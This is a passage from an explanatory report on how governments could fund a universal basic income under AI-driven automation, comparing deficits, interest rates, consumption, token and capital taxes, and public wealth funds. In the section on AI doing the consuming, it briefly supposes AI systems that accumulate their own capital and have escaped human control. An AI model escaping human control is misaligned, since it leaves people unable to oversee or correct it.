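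Other estimates lead to a similar conclusion over shorter periods. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find that what they call a once-in-a-generation productivity shock would cut the annual deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036, but that five side effects of AI could offset more than half of this improvement. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, income might shift to lightly taxed capital, and interest rates and defence spending might rise.

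The Budget Lab at Yale University has produced several estimates, and the think tank Third Way compares one of them with a more cautious figure.

| Estimate | Cut in the annual deficit, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Cautious estimate reported by Third Way | 0.3% |
| Yale, after supporting displaced workers | 0.8% |
| Yale, before supporting them | 1.6% |
| Harris and colleagues, after side effects | Less than 2% |
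| Harris and colleagues, before side effects | About 4% |
| Cost of the smaller UBI | 5% |

The Yale researchers also tested how much support for displaced workers the growth could fund. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035 without an AI boom, and 108% with a boom and modest support. More generous support, worth around $42,000 a person, raises the second figure to 112%. A UBI costing 5% of GDP would add about 50 percentage points of GDP to the debt in ten years, far more than the boom saves. Growth from AI could plausibly fund large payments to people who lose their jobs, but not a much smaller payment to everyone.

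That boom was a moderate one, in which output per hour grew by 2.5% a year, according to Fortune (2026). In a later Yale scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year while labour's share of income falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is then $216 billion higher, Harici reports, compared with a projected deficit of $2.2 trillion. Divided equally, the extra revenue would come to a little over $600 per person. The gain in revenue would be about twice as large if income did not shift towards capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*

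### Would AI raise interest rates?

Faster growth makes debt easier to carry only if interest rates do not rise just as much. Historically, rates have tended to rise with productivity growth, according to Fortune's report on the Yale research. Companies borrow more when new investments look profitable, and people who expect to be richer save less today, which pushes rates up.

CBO assumes that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. In Dynan and colleagues' first scenario, this rise reduces the improvement in debt after 30 years by about a quarter, from 51 points to 39.

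The increase in interest rates could be smaller. Dynan and colleagues point out that an AI boom might attract foreign savings, which would hold rates down. The shift of income towards the wealthy should also increase saving. But if companies keep building data centres and power stations for many years, their demand for finance could push rates up further.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models two of these forces. Advances in AI increase the demand for borrowed money, whereas longer lives increase saving, because people have more years of retirement to pay for. In the simulation, a rise in life expectancy lowers the real interest rate by about 0.2%. If AI lengthened lives by improving medicine, it could therefore make public debt cheaper, though Harris and colleagues expect longer lives to also increase spending on pensions and health care.

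Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that in research by Harris and colleagues, higher interest rates would add about $60 billion to debt-service costs. This is small compared with the $2.2 trillion that AI could take off the deficit. But a large rise in rates would be expensive. Once the government had replaced all its old bonds, each extra percentage point of interest would cost about 1% of GDP a year, a fifth of the cost of the smaller UBI, before counting any debt from the UBI itself.

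If growth speeds up unexpectedly, the government keeps paying the old, lower interest rates on its existing bonds until they mature, and the debt ratio falls for several years. If investors expect the boom in advance, rates may rise before the extra tax revenue arrives. A Barclays economist quoted by Hargreaves Lansdown worries that in a recession the boom "may not come quick enough before the market gets nervous".

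Borrowing could become much cheaper once the investment boom was over, as in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, where interest rates eventually fall towards zero.

### What if growth is much faster?

All of these scenarios are modest compared with some predictions about AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews predictions ranging from Acemoglu's small near-term productivity gains to explosive growth, which would require demanding conditions. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), growth would probably speed up if human thinking stopped being essential to production.

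Very fast growth would change the answer if the payment rose only with prices. The next table returns to the full UBI of $15,000 a year, which costs 16% of GDP at the start. It assumes a constant population and an interest rate equal to growth, so the results differ only because the payment shrinks relative to the economy.

| Growth a year, after inflation | Cost of the UBI after 20 years | Debt added over 20 years |
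|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, CBO's long-run average | 11.4% of GDP | 274% of GDP |
| 3.5%, economists' forecast with rapid AI | 8.0% | 235% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 150% |
| 18%, as in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario | 0.6% | 101% |

If the economy grew 3.5% a year, the debt would still be very large. With 18% growth, the government could borrow the full $15,000 a year for everyone indefinitely, and the added debt would level off at about 105% of GDP. After ten years of that growth, the payments would equal only about 3% of GDP, while a 15% tax on the income added by growth would raise about 12% of GDP. The government could therefore soon stop borrowing for the UBI.

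The table does not assume cheap borrowing, because an investor who could earn 18% a year from data centres would be unlikely to lend to the government at 4%. Debt from before the boom would shrink faster. If prices were stable, a bond that paid 4% would shrink by about 12% a year relative to GDP until it matured.

The result also depends on the payment staying at $15,000 while the economy becomes 27 times larger. If the payment rose in line with GDP, it would cost 16% of GDP every year and add 320 points in 20 years, whatever the growth rate. Growth can carry the debt from a fixed minimum income much more easily than the debt from an income that gives people without jobs a constant share of what AI produces. Musk's "high income" sounds more like a constant share.

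A government also needs to be able to tax the growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes an economy in which almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital. In its most extreme case, AI systems accumulate capital of their own and receive a growing share of output. Debt could then be small relative to GDP but large relative to the income the government can tax.

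Finally, the growth has to come early. Even at 18% growth, about 85 of the 101 points of debt build up in the first ten years, while the payments are still large relative to the economy. If growth stayed at 1.7% for five years before the boom, the government would add 77 points of debt in those five years.

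## Which taxes could pay for a basic income when wages shrink?

Governments raise much of their money from taxes on pay, so job losses cut revenue just as more people need help. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) puts the tax on a worker in rich countries at about a third of what that worker costs to employ. When AI does the same job, the money that paid for the worker becomes profits or capital gains, which governments tax much less.

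In the example of a hundred adults, the six workers who lost their jobs cost $360,000 a year to employ and would have brought in about $120,000 in tax. If the owners of capital receive that $360,000 instead and pay 15% of it in tax, the rate Dynan and colleagues assumed for the extra income from AI, the government collects $54,000. It loses more than half of the revenue from those jobs in the same year that it starts paying out $1.2 million in UBI.

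Higher taxes on the remaining wages can make up only so much. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the limit. Call labour's share of output *s*, the tax rate on wages τ (tau), and the response of working hours to take-home pay ε (epsilon). A higher rate takes more of each wage, but people work less and output falls, so revenue is proportional to

$$\tau\,(1-\tau)^{\varepsilon s}$$

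This is highest when the tax rate is 1/(1 + ε*s*), which gives a maximum revenue, as a share of output, of

$$\frac{s}{1+\varepsilon s}$$

If ε is 0.5, a middling value, the limits are:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most revenue possible, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of GDP. A UBI of a little over $1,000 a month for every adult would cost another 11%. By this formula, taxes on wages could cover both only while labour's share stayed above 44%, and near that level the tax rate would have to be more than 80%. In practice, wage taxes would fall short while labour's share was still well above 44%.

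These are shares of output, though, and AI may make output much larger. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20% while the economy quadrupled, total wages would still rise by a third. Wage taxes could then pay for a UBI fixed at today's level more easily than they can now, but not for one that kept pace with the economy.

### What each tax reaches

| What the government taxes or owns | What it reaches | How people and firms avoid it |
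|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Spending, whatever the source of the money | Saving, shopping abroad, unreported sales, doing more at home |
| Capital income | Interest, dividends and gains | Investing less, moving capital abroad |
| Corporate profit | Income left after a company deducts its costs | Paying fees to a sister company in a low-tax country |
| Wealth | Assets that residents own | Undervaluing assets, moving them abroad |
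| Compute, robots or tokens | AI hardware, or the use of AI models | Building elsewhere, changing what counts as a token |
| Publicly owned shares | Dividends and rising share prices | Companies can shift profits to firms in which the state has no stake |

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages and would tax consumption in the first, when AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. A consumption tax falls on wages, dividends and existing savings when people spend them. A lasting 25% tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on everything people already own.

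A consumption tax also leaves the return on saving unchanged. With a 25% consumption tax, someone who has $100 can buy $80 of goods today, or invest the money at 5% and buy $84 of goods next year. A 20% tax on investment income would cut that 5% return to 4%. People would save less, and firms would have less to spend on the machines that now produce nearly everything.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, replacing a tax on ordinary investment returns with a consumption tax can make some people better off and nobody worse off. But the proof requires that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes, and neither is true of someone whose skills have just lost their value.

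Consumption is about two thirds of US income, so a tax of roughly 16.5% on all consumption would pay for the UBI. A rate of about 54% would pay for the UBI and replace every existing tax. Recipients would pay the tax too. If the 16.5% tax raised prices by the same percentage, a $1,000 payment would buy what $858 buys today.

Owners who reinvest their income pay no consumption tax until they spend it. Raising the tax rate also increases evasion and gives people more reason to cook or repair things themselves. If such problems limit how high the consumption tax can go, the best policy in Korinek and Lockwood's model also taxes capital income, even though this discourages investment.

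Some economists would rather tax economic rent, which is income above what the owner needs to keep a resource in use. Examples include the value of bare land and the extra profit a company earns because it has no serious rivals. A tax on rent does little harm, since the owner would keep the resource in use anyway. But rent is hard to tell apart from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed, and if governments tax that reward by mistake, they discourage future investors.

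### An objection to UBI on a large scale

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government returns the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, agrees that consumption taxes will probably grow but rejects spending the revenue on a UBI "at scale". He points out that the model contains no other way to redistribute money, so it cannot show that a UBI is the best way. He would use negative tax rates to encourage work, including tasks that people find meaningful but nobody pays for today.

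Wage subsidies could become very large. If AI can do a $60,000 job for $18,000, an employer needs a subsidy of $42,000 to keep the worker. As AI gets cheaper, the subsidy approaches the whole wage, and the government is in effect paying people an income on condition that they go to work.

Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which found that payments should depend on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as structure in their daily lives or a more stable society. Weinzierl suspects that these benefits are large, but he calls this an intuition and offers no estimate.

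He is also less worried about taxing capital, because losing some investment would matter little in a very rich economy. Taxing the people who gained most from AI might help others accept the system as legitimate.

### When AI does the consuming

In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and use most of what they produce for their own purposes, such as building more computers. Human consumption becomes too small a share of the economy to tax. Korinek and Lockwood then compare taxing AI's capital to harvesting a growing forest, where the government has to decide how much to take each year.

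In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax on capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Suppose the capital starts at $100 and grows by 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax takes $4.80 in the first year and leaves $115.20 to grow. An 11% tax, which is better in the model if people are less willing to wait for their income, takes $13.20 and leaves $106.80. The lower tax raises less money each year for the first 14 years and more each year after that.

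Weinzierl asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would let people tax them at all. The calculation does not address this question, and it is more useful for a world in which people still control the AI but its owners reinvest nearly everything.

### How large would AI profits have to be?

A popular idea is to pay for a UBI from AI profits alone. If the UBI costs a share *b* of GDP and the government collects a share θ (theta) of AI profits, those profits must make up at least this share of GDP:

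$$\pi \ge \frac{b}{\theta}$$

To pay for a UBI that costs 11% of GDP, a tax rate of 15% would require a tax base equal to 73% of GDP. All US corporate profits now total roughly an eighth of GDP.

The next table shows how much the economy would have to grow to produce profits that large, on the generous assumptions that all growth becomes AI profit and that the government needs none of the revenue for anything else.

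| Government's share of AI profits | Growth needed if the payment stays fixed | Growth needed if the payment rises with GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 73% | 275% |
| 28% | 39% | 65% |
| 33% | 33% | 49% |
| 50% | 22% | 28% |

The 28% rate is Dynan and colleagues' estimate of what companies and shareholders together pay on unusually high profits. With growth of 3.5% a year, a government that collected 15% of profits could afford the fixed payment after 16 years and the rising one after 38. If it collected a third, it could afford them after about 8 and 12 years. Going from a third to half would shorten the waits much less.

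Competition could reduce or even eliminate the profits that would fund a basic income. Suppose an AI service costs $40 to provide and sells for $100, and the government takes a third of the $60 profit, or $20. If rivals push the price down to $70, customers save $30, but the profit halves and tax revenue falls to $10. A consumption tax loses less revenue, because people can spend what they save on other taxed goods and services.

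*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a surcharge on the AI rents of large firms with substantial income from AI. The money would go to poorer workers and people in exposed occupations, not to everyone. The surcharge would take effect only when an indicator of workers' incomes and concentrated rents turned negative, which would suit uncertain times. According to the paper, though, governments would first need a way to measure the rents.

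### Taxes on tokens and compute

Several American proposals would tax the use of AI. According to Wossnig, the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, the small unit of text that AI models process. Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a token tax to pay for a workforce fund. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed adding 10% to what customers pay for tokens. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models.

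None of these proposals would come close to paying for a UBI. To raise 11% of US GDP, about $3.5 trillion, a 3% levy would need AI revenue of $117 trillion a year, more than three times the size of the economy. Even the 10% surcharge would need $35 trillion. Most of the proposals are for smaller funds to help displaced workers.

The writer Dave Friedman objects that AI companies decide what counts as a token, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. He adds that the price of a token has been falling about 200-fold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens would be 10% of a $10 price but 20 times a 5-cent price. This is a good argument against Cuban's fixed charge, but not against Weinberg's surcharge or Amodei's levy, which fall along with prices.

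Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when people buy AI services for themselves, much like a sales tax. If a hospital or a factory had to pay, it would use less AI even where AI was the cheapest way to produce something. They have the same worry about taxes on compute and robots, and would mostly save those for the second stage. (The automation tax described earlier is meant to discourage layoffs, so less automation is its purpose.)

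*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that token taxes will fade as a source of revenue for a different reason. Once software can do all essential work, it is easy to copy, but the computers and robots needed to run it are scarce. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of that hardware, and almost none to the owners of the software. Wossnig instead assumes that anyone can buy more chips, so competition drives down the return on hardware and the lasting profit goes to whoever owns the best model.

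The choice of tax depends heavily on whether hardware stays scarce or the profit comes from the models. In the first case, governments need to tax physical capital, which is easy to find. In the second, they have to tax an asset that a company can assign to almost any country.

### Countries that own AI and countries that import it

Wossnig's model simulates the second case over 600 periods, with 2,000 households along with firms, a government and the rest of the world. It is stock-flow consistent, like the Levy model described earlier. It is also agent-based, which means that each household has its own wealth and rate of return, and inequality develops from those differences.

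In the model, firms use robots alongside people in routine jobs, and AI alongside people in office and professional jobs. The owner of the AI charges well above cost, and this extra profit is set at a quarter of the value that AI and these office and professional workers produce together, or about 13% of the country's output.

In a country like the United States, which owns the AI, that money stays at home but goes to shareholders. This raises inequality, but ordinary taxes on dividends, capital gains and wealth can reach those shareholders. A 5% wealth tax lowers inequality to roughly the level in a country that imports its AI.

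In a country like Britain, the money paid for AI goes abroad. A British law firm that uses an American model deducts the licence fee as a cost, so Britain collects no corporate tax on it. A British wealth tax does not apply to the model's American owner either. Britain can still tax the payment at source, where the customer is, before it leaves the country. The table shows what happens to such a country once AI is widespread.

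| What the importing country taxes | Revenue, as a share of output | Share of its capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| Robot income, at 15% | 1.5% | 64% |
| Revenue from AI, at 10% | 3.7% | 51% |
| Licence fees leaving the country, at 30%, returned to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robots and AI revenue together | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is hard to avoid but misses most of the profit. The levy on AI revenue raises the same amount wherever the servers are. But if the foreign owner books its fees in a low-tax country, Wossnig estimates that revenue from a broad set of taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, so the levy needs strong rules against profit shifting.

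The combined taxes in the table raise less than half the cost of a UBI worth 11% of output. Paying for the full UBI would take 84% of the AI owner's profit. That share would fall to 44% if the profit grew to a quarter of output, which Wossnig considers possible as AI companies gain more power over prices.

In Wossnig's model, output ends up about 22% lower if AI companies respond to the taxes by offering less in the country. Revenue keeps rising with the tax rate, but the model limits how much damage the tax can do in each period, so this result does not rule out a rate at which revenue starts to fall. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies. Canada has repealed its digital tax, and India has dropped its own.

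The ownership figures are less reliable than the ranking of the taxes because they depend on the assumption that foreign owners spend their profits on the importing country's assets. If the owners instead took those profits home as goods, they would end up with none of the country's capital, but the country's output would be roughly 30% lower.

More competition in AI would also protect British ownership of British companies. If free models drove AI prices down to cost, foreigners would have no extra profit from AI to buy those companies, but Britain would also have no such profit to tax.

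### What happens when the tax base is too small

Wossnig also tests several ways to pay for a UBI in a simpler version of the model. In two of them, the government relies on a 15% income tax to fund both the UBI and running costs of 10% of output. It never balances its budget and has to borrow to pay interest on its existing debt. By the end, its debts exceed its assets by about 420 times output per person. With a 30% income tax, the government stays solvent and builds up a fund of shares.

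The figure of 420 is not a forecast, because debt at 2% interest doubles every 35 periods and the simulation runs for 600, by which time real lenders would have stopped lending. The economy itself is stable in every case, which is the more useful result. The debt grows without limit because the interest rate exceeds the growth rate, as in the debt equation in the previous section, and the taxes do not cover the difference. Both failing plans fail despite including public ownership of capital or a citizens' fund.

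This result is evidence against permanent borrowing in normal times, but not against borrowing in a slump. The model assumes that output is always at its potential, so firms never lack customers, and it includes no inflation or central bank. It therefore cannot test the best argument for deficit-funded payments, which is that they would restore lost spending.

### A payment that rises with capital income

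For a future in which wages nearly vanish, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* favours a UBI that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with that income. Suppose output is 100, capital earns 40 of it, and the government taxes that 40 at 20% to fund a UBI of 8. If AI then doubles output and raises capital's share to 90%, capital earns 180 and the UBI rises to 36. A UBI tied to prices would still be worth 8, and one tied to output would be worth 16. The government never has to borrow for the UBI because it pays out only what the tax raises.

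The paper's equations also describe a UBI with no tax behind it. If the payments equal a share *u* of all disposable income, and people have *F* left from wages and capital after tax, then

$$\text{total income} = \frac{F}{1-u}$$

With *F* at 100 and *u* at 10%, total income is 111. In theory, the payment works like a tax cut. An owner of capital who pays 20% tax keeps 80 of every 100. Dividing 80 by 0.9 gives 89, which is what the owner would keep if the tax rate were 11%.

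But the equation adds 11 to people's incomes without adding to output. As with any UBI funded by borrowing, output can rise to match the extra income only if the economy has unused capacity.

The paper concludes that a UBI does not affect inequality by itself, and that only the way a government funds it matters. This is true of the gap in dollars. If one person earns $50,000 and another earns $150,000, paying each of them $20,000 leaves them $100,000 apart. But the gap falls from 100% to 83% of average income, so the claim is too strong if it is meant to describe living standards, at least while the economy can produce more of what the poorer person buys.

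Owners can respond to heavy taxes on capital income by moving capital abroad, and the paper cites simulations by Benzell and Ye in support of international coordination. Owners would also have good reason to lobby for a UBI that grew more slowly than their profits.

To reduce tax avoidance, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that governments auction permits to build computers and robots and share the proceeds as a citizens' dividend. Companies would pay before they built, which would leave them fewer chances to hide income later. But the plan relies on countries agreeing to cap production and on close monitoring of the places where companies build.

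### Public wealth funds

A government can also collect capital income by owning capital. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a kind of insurance, because the shares should become more valuable if AI replaces most workers, just as tax revenue from wages dwindles. If AI does less than expected, the shares earn little, but most people still have wages to live on and pay tax from.

Some versions give the holdings to individuals, an idea known as universal basic capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that people should not be able to sell these holdings. Otherwise people who needed cash would sell to richer buyers, and ownership would become concentrated again.

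A public stake in AI companies would have to be large to fund a UBI. If the companies gave the public 5% of their shares, as Sam Altman has suggested, the public would be entitled to 5% of their profits. Even if those profits made up the entire economy, the public's share would be 5% of GDP, which is less than the 11% the UBI would cost.

A government could borrow to buy more shares. Wossnig's accounts, which count a government's shares as well as its debts, show how this differs from a deficit-funded UBI. If the government borrows $1 trillion and pays it out in cash, its net worth falls by $1 trillion because it has no new assets to set against the debt. If it spends the money on shares instead, its net worth doesn't change.

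If a fund borrows $1 trillion at 3.5% to buy shares that return 7% a year, it earns $35 billion a year after interest, or about $100 for each American. To cover the whole UBI, it would need around $100 trillion of shares, about three times US GDP. Buying on anything like that scale would push up share prices and interest rates, which would shrink the gap between share returns and interest rates.

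The extra return also compensates for risk. If share prices fell by 40%, the government would still owe $1 trillion but hold only $600 billion of shares. Today's prices already include the profits investors expect from AI, so the fund would do unusually well only if AI turned out more profitable than they expect.

If the government borrows to buy shares, it does little for someone who has just been laid off, because the money goes first to the people selling the shares, who are mostly well off and likely to reinvest it. Borrowing to fund a UBI gets money to households immediately, which would help most in a slump, but unlike shares, a UBI brings the government no income to pay the interest.

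## Who would gain and who would lose?

Borrowing postpones the cost of a basic income, and the people who eventually pay may not be the ones who gained from AI. Economists trace both groups with overlapping-generations models, such as Penn Wharton's. *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to simulating a deficit-funded UBI in an automating economy. In its simulation, the US government borrows for 20 years to pay for a UBI and then taxes better-paid workers. Every age and skill group in the country ends up at least as well off as it would have been without automation. In other models, a UBI leaves most people worse off.

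The model covers 17 regions, with capital free to move between them. People stay in one of three skill groups for life, and their children join the same group. "Skill" mostly means pay. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) describes the groups as the top 4% of earners, the next 20% and the remaining 76%. Each group starts with a third of all wages, so the average high-skilled worker earns 19 times as much as the average low-skilled one.

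### How firms choose to automate

Every year, firms choose between the technology of 2017 and the newest one, which relies more on capital and high-skilled workers. They pick whichever would produce more from the capital and workers available. With only one kind of labour, the comparison would be

$$\frac{\text{output with new technology}}{\text{output with old technology}}=\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\Delta\alpha}$$

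Here *K* and *L* are capital and labour, both adjusted for productivity, and Δα is the increase in capital's share of income. Firms automate if *K* is larger than *L*.

The researchers' figures for the United States imply that *K* is about 1.35 times *L*. In their main scenario, capital's share of income rises from 34.1% to 36.9% by 2050. That change alone would raise output by about 0.8% if capital and the workforce stayed at their 2017 levels. In a country where *K* was only 0.8 times *L*, the same technology would lower output by 0.6%, so firms would keep using the old technology until capital became cheaper.

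The direct gain from automation is small, but capital then moves to the countries that can use it best. By 2050, US output is 5.1% higher than it would be without automation. Mexico never adopts the new technology, loses 9.2% of its capital to countries that do, and produces 3.6% less. Across the world, 71.5% of workers are worse off, and an American UBI would not help most of them.

This scenario extends the trends in US incomes between 1980 and 2017, so it is much milder than most predictions about AI.

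### What automation does to pay

The low-skilled group's share of US income falls from 22% to 16.1% by 2050, a drop of 27%. The group's loss in pay is smaller because total income is 5.1% higher than it would have been without automation. Compared with that no-automation case, low-skilled pay is 22.9% lower and high-skilled pay is 28.8% higher.

Among Americans born in 2020, automation makes high-skilled workers better off by the equivalent of 24.2% of their lifetime consumption and low-skilled workers worse off by 12.8%. The average worker born that year loses 8%, even though the economy is larger.

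These losses depend on automation favouring the highest earners. Benzell and colleagues also simulate a technology that reduces all three groups' share of income equally, as a general-purpose AI might if it replaced executives as readily as call-centre staff. US output then rises by 6.1%, and low-skilled workers born between 1990 and 2050 gain 0.8% to 4.3% without any UBI. In this model, the case for compensation therefore depends much more on who AI replaces than on how much it automates.

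### A UBI with 20 years of borrowing

In the main scenario, the researchers look for the smallest UBI that would leave no group of Americans worse off than without automation. Economists call a change that helps some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. The payment is $250 a month per adult in 2025 and $650 in 2050, in 2017 dollars, according to the researchers' column for VoxEU. It comes on top of existing benefits and costs 1.9% of GDP in 2025, 5.1% in 2050 and 3.9% in 2100.

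The government borrows the money until 2037, when public debt reaches 151% of GDP, up from 106%. It then introduces a separate income tax on middle- and high-skilled workers. High-skilled workers' tax rates rise by 10 to 14 percentage points, to around 50%, and middle-skilled workers' rates rise by 3.5 to 5 points. The top 4% cannot pay for everything, so the middle group must cover a fifth to a third of the cost.

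In this model, unlike the earlier ones, borrowing lets the government wait 20 years and then tax younger workers, who gain far more from automation than older workers do. A high-skilled worker born in 1951 gains only 1.5% from automation, because most of the increase in pay comes after retirement. An immediate tax would take more than that from many people near the end of their careers, and a delay much shorter than 20 years would still leave some older people worse off.

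The table compares three groups with how they would have fared without automation.

| US workers | Automation alone | Automation with UBI |
|---|---|---|
| High-skilled, born in 1980 | +8.7% | +4.7% |
| High-skilled, born in 2050 | +24.2% | +4.5% |
| Low-skilled, born in 2020 | −12.8% | About 0% |

Low-skilled workers born before 1980 gain 2% to 5%, because they receive the UBI but bear less of the fall in pay. Those born after 1990 only break even, since the UBI makes up for their losses from automation but gives them no share of the gains.

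People work less under the UBI and its taxes, so output is 2.3% lower in 2050 and 2.5% lower in 2100 than under automation alone. Output in 2050 is still about 2.7% higher than it would have been without automation.

### What the result relies on

In *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*, a short statement of the proposal, Ye and Benzell stress that high-skilled workers keep a gain of 3% to 15%, but this gain is relative to a world that never automates. If automation is going to happen anyway, the UBI takes away about four fifths of the gain for high-skilled workers born in 2050 and lowers the lifetime welfare of young middle-skilled workers by 2% to 4%. These workers would have good reason to vote against the tax when it came due.

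The model also assumes, like Korinek and Suh's, that automation lowers pay but puts nobody out of work. An equal payment suits this case because low-skilled workers all lose a similar amount. In 2050 the payment is worth roughly a quarter of a low-skilled worker's annual wage, which is close to what each of them has lost. Someone who lost the whole wage would still be short by about three quarters of it.

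Cheap borrowing also helps. In the model, ageing populations and high saving by households in China and India lower the worldwide return on capital, which is also the interest rate governments pay, from 6.0% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2050. So far, however, the US government's long-term borrowing costs have risen.

Interest rates would be much higher if automation were faster. When Benzell and colleagues make capital's share rise ten times as quickly, the return on capital in 2050 is 8.7%. A dollar borrowed for 20 years grows to $1.88 at 3.2% and to $5.30 at 8.7%. Faster economic growth would make the larger sum easier to repay, but they test a UBI funded by borrowing only with slow automation.

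They also assume that the government raises other taxes to keep the rest of its debt constant relative to GDP, an assumption they call optimistic. Even without automation or a UBI, the average tax on an extra dollar of American wages rises from 40.8% in 2017 to 55.4% in 2100.

### Automation at ten times the speed

In 2024, Benzell and Ye revisited the tenfold case as a scenario for transformative AI. Capital's share of US income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. The gain in US output by 2050 is 71% in the paper's summary but 75% in its main text. The 2021 paper reported 115% for a similar scenario, so none of these figures is precise.

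The summary also describes world output as "virtually unchanged" in 2050, but the text calls the effect on global GDP "massively positive". Timing explains much of the difference. People who expect to be rich save less, which slows investment until mid-century, and the larger gains come later. China cannot afford to adopt the newest technology until 2046.

In this model, low-skilled Americans' average annual pay rises by only $10,000 between 2022 and 2060, compared with $350,000 for the high-skilled. Yet low-skilled people born in 2020 are 49% better off over their lives than they would be under slow automation, and high-skilled people are 70% better off. Little of the 49% gain comes from pay. Much of the rest probably comes from public benefits, which grow with the economy, and from higher returns on savings.

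If fast automation also favours top earners, however, the low-skilled group, three quarters of the population, sees its share of national income fall from 22% to 4% by 2060. Every low-skilled person born before 2060 is worse off, as is every middle-skilled person born before 2035. Output grows only about half as much, because high-skilled workers become a bottleneck.

If output in this case is 37% higher than under slow automation, low-skilled pay falls from 22 units to 5.5, out of a total output of 137. By a rough calculation, replacing it through a UBI paid equally to everyone would cost about 16% of GDP, three times the peak cost of the 2021 scheme.

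Benzell and Ye test a much smaller payment of $5,000 a year for every person, which would cost a little over 5% of today's GDP. In these runs, the government funds the payment by raising taxes from the start rather than borrowing. With either a progressive income tax or a consumption tax, the UBI makes low-skilled people considerably better off and everyone else worse off, and it lowers output in 2050 by 2% to 3%. Low-skilled people do best under the income tax because they would pay part of a consumption tax themselves.

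A corporate tax makes all three groups worse off if only one country raises it, because firms that rely on capital move abroad. In the 2021 simulation, funding a UBI worth 5% of GDP with this tax would have required a rate of nearly 100%. International agreement on corporate taxes would make this tax a more attractive option.

The paper also tests a way of spreading ownership, the approach Sam Altman now prefers. The government pays low- and middle-skilled people aged 21 to 35 a subsidy of $500 a year until 2030 and discourages them from spending, so that each builds up about $50,000 in extra savings. This helps low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009, but it reduces output by 5% by 2100. The benefit is modest partly because the model treats people as worse off when they save more than they want to while young. Giving them shares instead would avoid this problem.

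Benzell and Ye did not simulate an economy in which capital earns 90% of income or more. In early attempts, countries such as Mexico lost so much capital that their governments could not pay planned benefits. Later, growth was so fast that governments had more revenue than they could use in the model.

### A model in which later generations lose

Daruich and Fernández, whose output forecast appears above, reach a much bleaker result. Their model follows families rather than skill groups. Parents decide how much to work, save, spend on their children's skills and pass on to them. The children then decide whether to go to college.

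In a 2022 revision, every adult receives $8,000 a year in 2000 dollars, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, funded by a tax on wages. A 2021 version gave $11,000 to each two-adult household. The two versions reach different results for people who are already adults when the payments start.

| | 2021 version | 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Adults when the UBI starts, on average | +1.0% | −6.0% |
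| People born in the long run | −9.1% | −22.3% |
| Long-run output | −12.9% | −19.9% |
| Rise in the tax on an extra dollar of wages | 21 points | 35 points |
| Long-run hours worked | 3% to 7% lower | 21% lower |

In the 2021 version, older people gain while the young and unborn lose. The gains were small, and they shrank when the researchers counted the effect on recipients' grown-up children. In the revision, every generation loses on average, and only 26.5% of adults would favour the policy. The quarter of adults with the lowest cognitive skills still gain 1.7%, while the top quarter lose 13.2%. Daruich and Fernández's 2024 article also reports large losses.

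Much of the difference between versions seems to come from how much people cut their hours. Some evidence supports the stronger response. American lottery winners earn about $2.34 less per year for every $100 they win, and people in the revised model respond similarly. Swedish winners earn only $1.31 less. When the researchers make people less responsive to changes in take-home pay, adults lose 2.1% and later generations lose 11.7%.

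The losses compound. People save less because the UBI protects them against bad years, and because higher taxes leave them with less to save. Capital falls by 27%, which reduces wages and the revenue from taxes on capital, so the government has to tax wages even more. Parents respond by spending 11.5% less on their children's skills and passing on 32% less money. The cost of the UBI rises from 18% of GDP to 28%, mainly because GDP shrinks.

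Daruich and Fernández rule out borrowing because any gains might then come from the deficit rather than the UBI, but one of their tests suggests its likely effects. If a single generation receives the payments and nobody's taxes rise, its members are 27.3% better off and their children are 8.4% better off. If that generation has to cover the cost, its members lose 4.0% and their children lose 5.7%. A deficit would give the first recipients something close to the gain without higher taxes and leave later generations, who already lose the most in this model, to pay for it.

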